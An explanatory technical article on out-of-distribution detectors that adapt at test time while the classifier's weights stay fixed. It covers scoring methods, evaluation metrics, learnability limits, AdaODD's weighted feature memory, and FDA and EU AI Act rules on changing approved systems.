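# Out-of-distribution detection that adapts at test time while the classifier stays fixed

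## Detecting unfamiliar inputs, and why test data helps

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs that belong to none of the classes a classifier was trained on. A classifier trained on ten kinds of object will assign any image to one of the ten, so a system that relies on it needs another way to reject unfamiliar inputs. Inputs from the training classes are called in-distribution (ID). A detector computes an OOD score for each input and rejects the input if the score is too low. In a hospital, a rejected scan might go to a doctor.

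Most detectors are static, meaning that engineers compute them once from the trained classifier and don't change them after deployment. But the inputs that arrive after deployment can show what unfamiliar inputs look like, which nobody knew during training. Test-time adaptation uses these unlabeled inputs to change the system. Some methods update the classifier itself, while fixed-classifier methods leave its weights unchanged and either store information about past inputs or add a small module.

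### Why confidence is a poor guide

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as airplanes, cats and trucks. In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) took a network trained on CIFAR-10 and gave it an image of a house number from another collection, SVHN. No CIFAR-10 class fits a house number, but the network gave one of them a probability of 99%, compared with 100% for a genuine CIFAR-10 photograph.

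Much of this comes from the arithmetic of the last layer. A network with $K$ classes outputs $K$ numbers, the logits $f_1(x),\dots,f_K(x)$. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by dividing each $e^{f_k(x)}$ by the sum of all $K$ such terms. These probabilities add up to one across the known classes, leaving none for "none of these". A value of 99% means only that one class's logit is well above the rest. Because the exponential grows so fast, with ten classes a lead of seven units over each of the others is enough. When Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%.

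A classifier's confidence tends to be lower on unfamiliar inputs, but not by enough to detect them reliably. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) found that a CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 80% on images of house numbers, against 95% on CIFAR-10 test images. A cut-off that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 images also accepted 78% of the house numbers. They also proved that the problem can get worse farther from the training data. A network built from ReLU units, which output either their input or zero, is linear within each of many regions of its input space. Almost any input, multiplied by a large enough factor, ends up in a region that extends to infinity, where one logit grows faster than the others and the confidence approaches 100%. Pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem does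 not directly cover images, but the CIFAR-10 network still assigned over 95% confidence to 99.9% of noise images that had been scaled up and then clipped to the legal range.

The problem begins before the softmax, in the features the network learns. An input's feature is the vector the network computes just before the final classification layer, and training shapes features only to separate the known classes. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then gave it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped heavily with the cats', since nothing in training had required the network to tell them apart. A standard detector based on distances between features did barely better than chance. An airplane could similarly be given features like a cat's or a dog's by a cat-dog classifier, if it happened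 to share whatever traits distinguish the two animals.

### Thresholds and the two usual measures

A detector gives each input $x$ a score $S(x)$, where a higher score means the input is more likely ID. It accepts the input as ID if the score is at least some threshold $\lambda$, and rejects it otherwise. Engineers usually set $\lambda$ so that 95% of held-out ID inputs pass, which requires no OOD examples. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts at that threshold, so lower is better. The 78% figure for house numbers above is an FPR95.

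The other common measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random ID input scores above a random OOD input, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. For the dogs it was 53.7%. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) counts a tie as one half in its definition.

Ten invented scores are enough to compute both:

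- ID inputs: 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4
- OOD inputs: 0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1

Accepting four of the five ID inputs would reach only 80%, so the threshold must drop to 0.4 to accept all five. Two OOD inputs, 0.7 and 0.5, also pass, so FPR95 is 2/5, or 40%. AUROC compares each ID input with each OOD input, giving 25 pairs, and counts 1 when the ID input scores higher and 0.5 for a tie. The OOD input at 0.7 scores below two ID inputs and ties with a third, which adds 2.5. The one at 0.5 scores below four, which adds 4, and the remaining three score below all five, which adds 15. The total is 21.5 out of 25, or 86%.

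If the weakest ID input had scored 0.15 instead of 0.4, the threshold would fall with it, four of the five OOD inputs would pass, and FPR95 would double to 80%, but AUROC would fall only to 78%. FPR95 depends on the lowest-scoring few per cent of ID inputs, while AUROC averages over all inputs, so the two can rank detectors differently. In Liu and colleagues' results for photographs of textures, the energy score, defined below, did better than softmax confidence on FPR95 (52.8% against 59.3%) but worse on AUROC (85.2% against 88.5%).

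Neither measure depends on how common OOD inputs are, so neither shows what share of a detector's rejections will be wrong in use. Suppose a detector with an FPR95 of 40% receives 1,000 inputs, ten of them OOD. It rejects six of the ten, along with about 50 of the 990 ID inputs, so nearly nine in ten rejections are mistakes. This matters a good deal for methods that learn from their own rejections.

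### Three static scores

The oldest and simplest score is the classifier's own confidence, the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x)=\max_k \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{j} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

This number is a misleading estimate of the probability that the classifier is right, but it can still rank inputs usefully. In a test of CIFAR-10 photographs against pictures of scenes, it reached an AUROC of 95%.

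Liu and colleagues' energy score keeps something that the softmax throws away, the overall size of the logits:

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x)=T\log\sum_{k} e^{f_k(x)/T}$$

$T$ is a temperature, often set to 1. (The energy itself is the negative of this expression; the sign is flipped here so that ID inputs score higher.) A three-class network gives the same confidence, 98.7%, for logits of 9, 4 and 4 as for logits of 5, 0 and 0, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The energy scores are 9.01 and 5.01. Training tends to raise this score for ID inputs, so a higher score suggests a more familiar input. For the house number, where confidence was 99% against 100%, the energy scores were 7.11 and 11.19. Averaged over six OOD collections, switching from MSP to energy cut FPR95 from 51% to 33% without retraining.

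The third score ignores the logits and looks at features. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, divide each feature $\phi(x)$ by its length, giving $z=\phi(x)/\lVert\phi(x)\rVert_2$, so that only its direction counts. They do the same for every training input, sort the training features by distance from $z$, and take the $k$-th nearest, $z_{(k)}$:

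$$S_{k\text{NN}}(x)=-\lVert z-z_{(k)}\rVert_2$$

An input far from its $k$-th neighbour gets a low score, with $k=50$ for CIFAR-10. The formula doesn't assume that the training features follow a particular distribution. The older Mahalanobis distance, the detector that failed on the dogs, instead fits a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to each class and measures how far an input lies from the nearest class centre.

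Sun and colleagues compared all four on one CIFAR-10 network. The figures are FPR95 in per cent.

| Score | SVHN (house numbers) | LSUN (scenes) | iSUN (scenes) | Textures | Places365 (scenes) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 59.7 | 45.2 | 54.6 | 66.5 | 62.5 | 57.7 |
| Energy | 54.4 | 10.2 | 27.5 | 55.2 | 42.8 | 38.0 |
| Mahalanobis | 9.2 | 67.7 | 6.0 | 23.2 | 83.5 | 37.9 |
| $k$-th neighbour | 28.0 | 18.5 | 24.7 | 26.7 | 47.8 | 29.2 |

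The $k$-th neighbour score has the best average, although it is not the best on any single dataset. Mahalanobis distance works very well on iSUN but barely works on Places365. An engineer who knew what kind of unfamiliar inputs to expect could use this table to choose a good detector, but a static detector has to be chosen before anyone knows. Better features also help. With a training loss that pulls inputs of the same class together, the average for the $k$-th neighbour score fell to 11.1%. However, this requires training the classifier differently, which isn't an option when the classifier has to stay fixed.

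### What ID data cannot guarantee

Each of these scores relies on a guess that unfamiliar inputs will produce low confidence, small logits, or features far from the training features. Fang, Li and colleagues proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) that no use of ID data alone can remove the need to guess.

In this setting, an algorithm trains only on ID examples and is then tested on a mixture of ID and OOD inputs in unknown proportions. It succeeds if, for every pair of ID and OOD distributions in some allowed set, its error approaches the best achievable as the training set grows. No algorithm succeeds if the allowed set contains every possible pair, so ID data alone cannot guarantee detection without further assumptions about the OOD inputs.

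A made-up example shows how overlap causes this. Suppose 10% of ID inputs fall in some region R, and so do all OOD inputs. If 2% of the traffic is OOD, accepting everything in R is better, because it gets 2% of all inputs wrong, while rejecting everything in R gets 9.8% wrong. If 20% of the traffic is OOD, accepting R gets 20% wrong and rejecting it gets only 8% wrong. The training data are identical in both situations, so any rule an engineer fixes beforehand will be the wrong one in one of them.

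Fang and colleagues showed that detection can remain unlearnable even when ID and OOD inputs never overlap, if the algorithm picks its rule from a family of limited complexity whose rules can accept infinitely many inputs. A finite sample leaves gaps, and OOD inputs may fall in them. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, showed that the result holds with no restriction on the family of rules, and even with no limit fixed in advance on how many examples the algorithm may draw. They also found that, without such a limit, detection becomes learnable if a minimum distance separates ID and OOD inputs, or if the two groups don't overlap and either one has a smooth enough density.

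Detectors do work to some degree despite these theorems. Garov and Chaudhuri think it plausible that the usual benchmarks have the helpful properties, and Fang and colleagues count far OOD, where the inputs clearly differ from the training classes, among the learnable cases. The theorems rule out a universal detector. Any detector's success depends on an assumption about OOD inputs that an engineer cannot check with ID data.

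Li and colleagues found the same dependence in four models trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 1,000 classes. They used OOD examples, which the Mahalanobis detector would not normally have, to select the most informative directions in feature space. The detector's AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average, but directions that suited one OOD collection made detection worse on others. Knowledge of OOD inputs can therefore help a lot, but it has to be about the inputs the detector actually receives.

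In their experiments, even a linear classifier trained on correctly labelled ID and OOD features could not fully separate the harder collections. This suggests that a fixed-classifier method that uses the same features has a similar limit, however much test data it sees, although a non-linear rule might do somewhat better.

### What the test inputs add

Based on the training data, we would expect 10% of inputs to fall in region R. If 2% of the traffic is OOD, the observed share is 11.8%; if 20% is OOD, it is 28%. Counting the inputs that fall in R would therefore be enough to choose the right policy, without any labels. This still assumes that ID inputs have not drifted into R since training, so unlabelled test data reduce the reliance on guesses but do not eliminate it.

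Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Model-free Test Time Adaptation for Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, argue for adaptation with a one-dimensional example. Their method, AdaODD, stores features of test inputs. In the example, each input is a single number $x$. ID inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD inputs follow one with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5. (The paper writes the second as $\mathcal{N}(2,1/2)$, but its results fit only if 1/2 is the standard deviation, not the variance.) OOD inputs tend to be larger, so the detector rejects everything above a cut-off. Under the earlier convention, the OOD score is $-x$.

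A cut-off $t$ accepts a share $\Phi(t)$ of ID inputs and misses a share $\Phi((t-2)/0.5)$ of OOD inputs, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Zhang and colleagues start from $t=1.96$, which they associate with 95% coverage of the ID inputs, and show that knowledge of the OOD inputs would justify lowering it to 1.35. Their example does not include the middle row below.

| Cut-off | ID inputs accepted | OOD inputs missed |
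|---|---|---|
| 1.96 | 97.5% | 46.8% |
| 1.645 | 95.0% | 23.9% |
| 1.35 | 91.1% | 9.7% |

Lowering the cut-off from 1.96 to 1.35 raises the share of OOD inputs caught from about 53% to about 90%. The paper reports a loss of 4% of ID accuracy, but the loss is about 6 points. The interval from −1.96 to 1.96 holds 95% of a standard normal distribution, but this detector rejects only values above the cut-off, so at 1.96 it accepted 97.5% of ID inputs. A cut-off of 1.645 accepts 95%, and it halves the number of OOD inputs missed at 1.96 without using any knowledge of OOD inputs. Compared with 1.645, adaptation raises the share of OOD inputs caught by another 14 points and the share of ID inputs rejected by about 4 points, which is still a good trade but much less dramatic than the one in the paper.

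Whether lowering the cut-off from 1.96 to 1.35 helps in practice depends on how many inputs are OOD. Among 1,000 inputs, half of them OOD, the lower cut-off catches about 186 more OOD inputs and wrongly rejects 32 more ID inputs. If only ten of the 1,000 are OOD, it catches about four more and wrongly rejects 63 more. If both kinds of error are equally bad, 1.35 is the best cut-off when roughly 32% of inputs are OOD. Below about 3%, accepting every input gives the fewest errors. Missing an OOD input may be far worse than needlessly rejecting an ID one, in which case a strict cut-off is worthwhile even when OOD inputs are rare. Someone has to make that judgement, and the example does not include it.

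It also leaves out the hardest part, which is identifying the OOD examples. In the simulation behind it, Zhang and colleagues gave the detector genuine OOD examples before the test began. A deployed detector has to guess which of its inputs are OOD, and wrong guesses can make it fail badly. The same paper tested a score that compares an input's distances to known ID and OOD examples. With a tenth of the test set supplied as true OOD examples, the score had an average FPR95 of 0.9% over four image collections. When the detector had to select the OOD examples itself, FPR95 was 99.8% and AUROC was 1.8%. An AUROC so far below 50% means that the ranking was reversed, with almost every OOD input placed above almost every ID input. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the store of OOD examples being empty at the start and to the wrong guesses that followed, and they designed AdaODD to avoid both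 problems.

### How the methods divide

The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorts methods that start from a trained classifier by how they use test inputs. Static detectors, which the survey calls post-hoc, score each input independently, so an input gets the same score whether it arrives first or thousandth. MSP, energy and the $k$-th neighbour distance are static detectors. Test-time adaptive methods let test inputs influence one another's scores.

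The survey then divides the adaptive methods by whether they change the classifier. Weight-updating methods, which the survey calls "model-optimization-based", refine the classifier on test inputs that they have provisionally labelled. AUTO learns mainly from suspected OOD inputs, with a safeguard against forgetting the original classes, while SODA and ATTA learn from both suspected ID and suspected OOD inputs. Fixed-classifier methods, which the survey calls "model-optimization-free", either keep a memory or fit an add-on module. AdaODD (spelled "AdaOOD" in the survey) and OODD keep a memory, a store of features from past inputs that the detector consults when it scores a new one. ETLT and GOODAT fit an add-on module, a separate set of parameters that computes or corrects the OOD score. The module is a linear regression from features to scores in ETLT and a mask for graph data in GOODAT.

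The name "optimization-free" is therefore slightly misleading, because it means only that the classifier's weights don't change. ETLT's regression and GOODAT's mask both still need fitting, and GOODAT has its own training losses. Having a memory doesn't make a method a fixed-classifier one either, since AUTO keeps a memory but also updates weights. A method counts as fixed-classifier if the classifier's weights are identical before and after it runs.

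## Deciding whether the classifier must stay fixed

A team that wants its detector to adapt has to decide early whether the classifier may change too, because the answer can rule out whole groups of methods. Lu and colleagues justify fixed-classifier methods in a single sentence of their survey, saying that changing the trained model is "infeasible in certain security-sensitive scenarios", but they don't say which scenarios or why. There are several possible reasons, and they restrict different things. Some prevent a team from changing the weights, while others prevent it from accessing them at all. A few apply as much to a changing memory as to a changing classifier, so keeping the weights fixed doesn't satisfy them.

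### Reasons to leave the weights alone

One reason to keep the classifier fixed is regulatory approval. Suppose a hospital uses a classifier to read X-rays, and the regulator approved it based on the manufacturer's tests of one particular set of weights. If the weights change with every batch of scans, the hospital will soon be running a classifier that nobody has tested. The new version may be better at spotting unfamiliar scans, but it may also be worse at reading ordinary ones.

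In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. It doesn't need this if the FDA has already authorised the change as part of a "predetermined change control plan". According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the plan should describe the intended changes, the method for making and testing them, and their benefits and risks. One hypothetical example is software that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The plan lets the manufacturer retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as sensitivity stays within an agreed margin of the original device's. In one scenario, the retrained model can also predict instability before it starts. The manufacturer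 would need a new submission to claim that the device can do this, because the plan didn't cover it.

Approval doesn't strictly require fixed weights, but the manufacturer has to foresee the changes and show that each one meets criteria set beforehand. That is hard for a classifier that updates itself on unlabelled scans, because nobody knows in advance what it will learn.

The classifier may also have to stay fixed because some systems check the weight file before loading it. Before release, engineers compute a hash of the file, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the file changes, and sign the hash with a private key. The device recomputes the hash when it starts and won't load a file that doesn't match. This check catches tampering and corrupted downloads, but it also blocks changes meant to improve the classifier, so a bedside monitor built this way would reject its own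 adapted weights at the next restart. Engineers could give the monitor a key to sign its own updates, but then anyone who took control of the monitor could sign weights too, and a valid signature would no longer show that a person had approved them.

A memory avoids this problem because engineers can keep it in a separate file that the check doesn't cover. But then the signature doesn't protect the memory, so someone could tamper with it and influence which inputs the detector accepts.

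Sometimes the team can't change the weights. A company may use a classifier that runs on a vendor's servers, and the vendor has good reason not to let one customer's images alter a model that serves all the others. A camera whose weights are stored in a read-only chip has the same limitation. The team can still keep a memory on its own server, or in a small writable store beside the chip, if it can obtain the features. If the vendor returns only a label and a probability, the team would have to ask for the features or compute its own with a second network, which may separate ID and OOD inputs better or worse than the original.

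The training data may also be unavailable. *GOODAT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024), a method for classifiers of graph data, gives the example of federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. A hospital that later deploys such a model may never see the other hospitals' records. Missing training data doesn't strictly require freezing the weights, since an engineer can update a classifier on test inputs alone. But unless the hospital has labelled scans of its own, it can't check whether an update has damaged the classifier's performance on the original classes. Missing training data also rules out some detectors that leave the weights unchanged, such as the $k$-th neighbour score, which compares each input with the training features.

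Finally, investigators may need to reproduce a decision long after it was made, for example if the detector accepted a scan it should have rejected and a patient was harmed. With a static detector, they need only the scan and the software version. If the classifier has been changing, they also need its weights from when the scan arrived. If the detector uses a memory, they need the memory's contents from that time, because the score depends on them.

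The difference is mainly in storage. ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, has about 25.6 million weights, so one copy takes about 100 megabytes at four bytes per weight. Saving a copy after each of a million inputs would take about 100 terabytes. Each ResNet-50 feature has 2,048 numbers, so logging the features of all million inputs takes about 8 gigabytes. An engineer could then rebuild the memory at any point by replaying the log in order. The engineer could also replay weight updates from logged inputs, but small differences in arithmetic between processors can build up over thousands of updates. Replaying a memory involves less arithmetic, although a rounding difference close to a threshold could still change what the detector stores.

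### Whether a changing memory counts as a change

If an OOD detector's memory determines whether a scan goes to a doctor, a change in the memory's contents can affect patients as much as a change in the weights. A manufacturer might argue that the memory is only data collected by an unchanged program, since the weights, the code and the rule for updating the memory are all exactly as approved. This is a fair description of the software, but it doesn't address the risk to patients, which is the reason for requiring approval.

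The FDA's guidance supports the broader view. It describes devices ranging from mostly "locked" ones, which change once a year or less, to ones that change continuously as they adapt to new data. A detector that stores features after every scan fits the second description, even if its classifier never changes. The guidance isn't binding, and whether a particular memory needs a plan depends on how much it could affect safety or effectiveness. A manufacturer would still be unwise to assume that a frozen classifier exempts the rest of the device. The August 2025 edition of the guidance keeps the three-part plan.

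The FDA will consider plans for automatic changes, although it regards them as more complex and suggests that manufacturers set boundaries on them. For a memory, these might include a maximum size, a limit on how far the threshold can move, and an alarm if the detector suddenly starts rejecting many more inputs. The manufacturer should also state in the plan whether every device will change in the same way. Memories at two hospitals will normally diverge because the hospitals receive different scans, so the manufacturer would have to explain which local conditions justify the difference. It would also need to test a changed device against both the original and the previous version. If a manufacturer doesn't follow an authorised plan, the FDA would generally consider the device adulterated and misbranded, and could seize it or seek an injunction.

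The European Union's AI Act has a similar rule for "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices and tools for screening job applicants. A "substantial modification" triggers a new assessment of whether the system complies with the Act. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), an analysis from a Brussels think tank, explains that a change is substantial if the original assessment didn't foresee it and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. A customer who makes such a change can become the system's legal provider and take on the provider's duties.

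CERRE proposes that official guidance on changes that may alter a system's risks should cover changes to safeguards, including input filters and safety thresholds. An OOD detector is an input filter with a threshold. In one of CERRE's examples, a personnel department uses the vendor's settings page to adjust the scoring weights and lower the cut-off for shortlisting candidates. The risks may shift even though nobody has changed the code or the training data. CERRE leaves open whether this change would be substantial, and its list is a proposal rather than law, but the same question applies to a detector that moves its own threshold.

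Under the Act, changes in a system that keeps learning don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance, documented them and had them assessed. CERRE adds that they must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. This exemption resembles the FDA's approach. It suits a memory fairly well, because an engineer can specify its update rule and bound the effect on the score. It is much harder to bound a gradient update's effect on every class prediction.

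Freezing the classifier can also reduce the work if a new assessment is necessary. CERRE notes that under the EU's general guide to product rules, manufacturers needn't repeat tests on aspects that a modification leaves unaffected. A manufacturer that can show the weights are identical may therefore be able to reuse its tests of the classifier on a fixed set of images. This reasoning doesn't extend to tests of the complete system, because the detector determines which of the classifier's predictions users can rely on.

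These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because technical standards and national assessment arrangements were late. According to AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and education. Systems that are high-risk because they form part of a regulated product have until 2 August 2028.

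The same regulation clarifies that an AI system is a "safety component" only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Being a safety component can make a system high-risk. A detector meant to prevent misdiagnosis seems to meet the definition, but one that only makes a sorting line more efficient does not. So in some products, the detector could face as much scrutiny as the classifier.

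### What a frozen classifier does and doesn't guarantee

A frozen classifier gives the same class prediction for the same input, whatever the system has seen in between, but only if every part of it is frozen. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale internal values using averages saved during training. If an engineer leaves these layers in training mode, they use averages from the current batch instead, and the prediction for one image can depend on the others processed with it. The saved averages also drift, so the hash needs to include them. Even with everything frozen, a different processor or software library may round differently and occasionally flip a very close decision.

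The guarantee doesn't cover whether the system accepts the input. For example, a hypothetical detector might describe each input with a single number, its feature, and give it a starting score. It rejects and stores any input that scores below 0.5, and it also rejects any input whose feature is within 1 of a stored one. Image A arrives first, with feature 3.0 and score 0.6. The detector accepts it because nothing is stored yet, and the classifier labels it "cat". Image B comes next, with feature 3.4 and score 0.3, and the detector rejects and stores it. If A arrives again, the classifier still labels it "cat", but the detector now rejects it because its feature is only 0.4 away from B's. If B had come first, the detector would have rejected A both times.

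The accuracy that users see can therefore change while the classifier stays the same. Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 test images correctly. If the detector accepts 80 of them, 76 of which are labeled correctly, users see 95% accuracy. If it later accepts a different 80, only 72 of which are labeled correctly, they see 90%. The classifier's accuracy on all 100 images is 90% in both cases, so a team that monitored only that figure would miss the drop.

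An adapting detector could also worsen the performance of any later system whose designers tested it on the original mix of accepted scans. CERRE describes a similar problem in a hospital where one system estimates the risk of surgery and another uses that estimate to decide when to raise an alarm on the ward. An approved update to the first system can make the second perform worse, even though nobody has changed the second.

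Rollback is simple if the classifier hasn't changed. An engineer can restore the original detector by clearing the memory or switching off the add-on module, without interrupting classification. But this discards everything useful the detector has learned. Restoring an earlier version of the memory requires a saved copy or a log, just as restoring earlier weights does. Rollback doesn't correct past decisions, so the operator also needs to know which version produced each one.

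Teams that want adaptation but can't accept a system that changes with every input can have the detector collect features without using them until the next release. Every month, say, an engineer tests the updated memory on labelled examples, signs it and releases it as a new version. Between releases the whole system is fixed, so the approved version is the one that runs and incidents are easy to reproduce. However, the detector will be slow to react to a new kind of OOD input, which may matter a great deal if such inputs arrive in short bursts. A team with write access could also release new classifier weights on the same schedule. The argument for freezing the classifier would then depend less on security and more on how well each method performs.

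### What access each method needs

Teams should find out what access they have to the model before comparing accuracy figures, because a fixed-classifier method may still need access to the model's internals. GOODAT, for example, fits its mask by gradient descent, which requires gradients to pass through the classifier, so a team that can obtain only features couldn't run it. The table lists each kind of access with methods that depend on it.

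| Access needed | Examples | Where the team may lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Features of test inputs, with a starting OOD score | ETLT's regression; a memory filled only from test inputs | An online interface that returns only labels or probabilities |
| Features of training inputs | The $k$-th neighbour score; a memory that starts with training features | Federated learning, or a vendor that won't share its data or the features computed from it |
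| Gradients through the classifier | GOODAT's mask | An online interface, or a chip that can only run the network forwards |
| Write access to the weights | AUTO, SODA and ATTA | Signed weight files, read-only chips, shared online models, or an approval that doesn't cover weight changes |

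## Keeping a growing memory of test features

The most direct way to learn from test inputs without changing the classifier is to store their features alongside the training features and search both, as AdaODD does. Zhang and colleagues built it on the static nearest-neighbour detector of Sun and colleagues, so it needs the features of the training set and of each new input, but no gradients or write access to the weights.

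The static detector stores only training features, so being close to one suggests that an input is in-distribution. Once the memory also contains suspected outliers, being close to an entry may be evidence that the input is out-of-distribution. AdaODD gives each entry a weight so that the score reflects this difference.

### The algorithm

Before deployment, an engineer divides each training feature by its length and stores it with a weight of 1. The engineer then sets the threshold $\lambda$ so that 95% of held-out ID inputs pass. For each new input $x$, the detector does the following:

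1. It computes the feature and divides it by its length, giving $z$.
2. It finds the $k$ nearest entries in the memory, ignoring their weights.
3. It multiplies each distance by the entry's weight $s_{(i)}$ and takes the negative of the average:

$$S(x)=-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}s_{(i)}\,\lVert z-z_{(i)}\rVert_2$$

4. It accepts the input if $S(x)\ge\lambda$ and rejects it otherwise.
5. If $S(x)<\gamma\lambda$, it stores $z$ as an outlier with weight $\kappa$. If $S(x)>\lambda/\gamma$, it stores $z$ as ID with weight 1.

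The engineer chooses $\gamma$ and $\kappa$, both at least 1. Scores are never positive and $\lambda$ is negative, so $\gamma\lambda$ is a stricter cut-off for outliers than $\lambda$. With $\lambda=-1$ and $\gamma=1.5$, the detector stores inputs that score below −1.5 as outliers and those above −0.67 as ID. It still classifies the inputs in between but doesn't store them. With $\gamma=1$ there is no gap, so the detector stores practically every input as either an outlier or ID.

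Zhang and colleagues use a two-dimensional example to show why outliers need a larger weight. They set $k=1$ and $\lambda=-1$. The memory holds training features at (0, 0) and (1, 1), and an OOD input arrives at (2, 2).

| Memory | Nearest entry to (2, 2) | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training features only | (1, 1), at distance 1.41 | −1.41 | Reject |
| Outlier added at (2.5, 2.5), $\kappa=1$ | (2.5, 2.5), at distance 0.71 | −0.71 | Accept |
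| Same outlier, $\kappa=5$ | (2.5, 2.5), at distance 0.71 | −3.5 | Reject |

Without extra weight, learning about an outlier makes the detector worse, because the outlier gives similar inputs a close neighbour. Any $\kappa$ above 1.41 fixes this case. (The example leaves out the normalisation step. Dividing by length would put (1, 1), (2, 2) and (2.5, 2.5) at the same point.)

### Inputs very close to a stored outlier

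The detector can miss the inputs that most resemble an outlier it has already caught, because the weight multiplies a distance, and a tiny distance is still small after multiplication by five. With $k=1$, $\kappa=5$ and $\lambda=-1$, the detector accepts any input within 0.2 of a stored outlier, and an exact copy gets the highest possible score, 0.

One such mistake can lead to others. Suppose $\gamma=1.5$ and an input is at (2.5, 2.4), which is 0.1 from the stored outlier. It scores −0.5, so the detector accepts it and also stores it as ID, since −0.5 is above −0.67. If the next input is at (2, 2), its nearest entry is the new one, which is 0.64 away and has a weight of only 1. The input scores −0.64 and the detector accepts it. Without the new entry, it would have scored −3.5.

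In practice $k$ is 50 or more, and averaging helps a lot. A single stored outlier contributes only one of the 50 terms, so an input that nearly coincides with it still gets a low score if the other 49 neighbours are far away. If all $k$ neighbours lie at the same distance $d$ and a share $p$ of them are stored outliers, the score is

$$S=-d\,\bigl(1+(\kappa-1)p\bigr)$$

With $\lambda=-0.5$ and $\kappa=10$, the static detector would accept an OOD input with $d=0.45$, but AdaODD rejects it once outliers make up just over 1% of its neighbours. AdaODD can also wrongly reject ID inputs. An ID input with $d=0.4$ should pass comfortably, but AdaODD rejects it once about 3% of its neighbours carry the outlier weight, even if they were given that weight by mistake.

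Averaging doesn't help if the same outlier arrives many times, as it might from a camera frozen on one frame. Suppose $k=50$, $\lambda=-0.5$, and the nearest training features all lie 0.9 from the frame. The first copy scores −0.9. Each stored copy then replaces a neighbour at 0.9 with one at distance zero, which multiplying by $\kappa$ doesn't change. With $\gamma=1$, the detector stores 23 copies as outliers and accepts the 24th. With $\gamma=1.5$, it stops storing copies after nine, when the score has risen to −0.74, and continues to reject the frame. An engineer could avoid the problem more directly by not storing near-duplicates, which adds little computation because the search has already found the nearest entry.

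### The likelihood argument

Zhang and colleagues justify the weighted score with a likelihood argument. They treat the training features as high-confidence examples of ID data, and the stored test features as low-confidence examples, since nobody has checked their labels. The score should behave like the logarithm of the probability that $x$ is ID given both sets, which they write as

$$S(x)\propto\sum_{i\in\text{high}}\log p_{\text{high}}(x\mid x_i)+\sum_{j\in\text{low}}\log p_{\text{low}}(x\mid x_j)$$

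Each term measures how plausible $x$ is as an ID input, judging from one stored example. The main assumption is that this plausibility falls exponentially with distance, and faster for low-confidence examples:

$$p_{\text{high}}(x\mid x_i)\propto e^{-a\lVert x-x_i\rVert_2},\qquad p_{\text{low}}(x\mid x_j)\propto e^{-b\lVert x-x_j\rVert_2},\qquad b>a$$

Taking logarithms turns the exponentials into distances multiplied by $-a$ or $-b$. Dividing by $a$ and keeping only the $k$ nearest examples gives AdaODD's score, up to a constant factor, with $\kappa=b/a$. Setting $\kappa=5$ therefore means assuming that plausibility falls five times as fast around a suspected outlier as around a training example.

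The assumption also explains why copies of outliers pass as ID. In this model, a suspected outlier still counts as evidence that nearby inputs are ID, though this evidence weakens quickly with distance. At zero distance both exponentials equal one, so a copy of an outlier looks as familiar as a copy of a training image.

The derivation also has a mathematical problem. Zhang and colleagues want $p_{\text{high}}$ to exceed $p_{\text{low}}$ for the same reference point, and say that $b>a$ achieves this. But if both are probability densities, each must integrate to one, so the one that falls faster must start higher, and $p_{\text{low}}$ would be larger close to the reference point. The derivation drops the constants that would show this. It is a reasonable motivation for the formula, but the evidence for AdaODD comes from its test results.

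Stored outliers plausibly matter more than stored ID inputs. The training set is usually much larger than the set of test inputs, so Zhang and colleagues expect extra ID features to make only a marginal difference. Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found the same in experiments on image, text and document features, where adding thousands of genuine ID features changed AUROC by less than half a percentage point. However, Balachandran treats AdaODD as a detector that stores only ID-looking inputs, so this result doesn't cover the weighted outliers, which probably supply most of AdaODD's benefit.

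### Why not compare ID and OOD directly?

If a detector has both ID and OOD examples, the textbook approach is a likelihood ratio, which compares how plausible an input is as ID with how plausible it is as OOD. A stored outlier would then count against nearby inputs, and copies of outliers would no longer be a problem. Zhang and colleagues tried a version that adds the distances to OOD neighbours and subtracts the distances to ID neighbours, so an input far from known outliers and close to training data should score highly.

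This is the score mentioned earlier, whose average FPR95 was 0.91% with true OOD examples and 99.77% when the detector chose its own. Across the four collections, the highest FPR95 with true examples was 2.82%, on photographs of textures, and the lowest with self-chosen examples was at least 99.6%.

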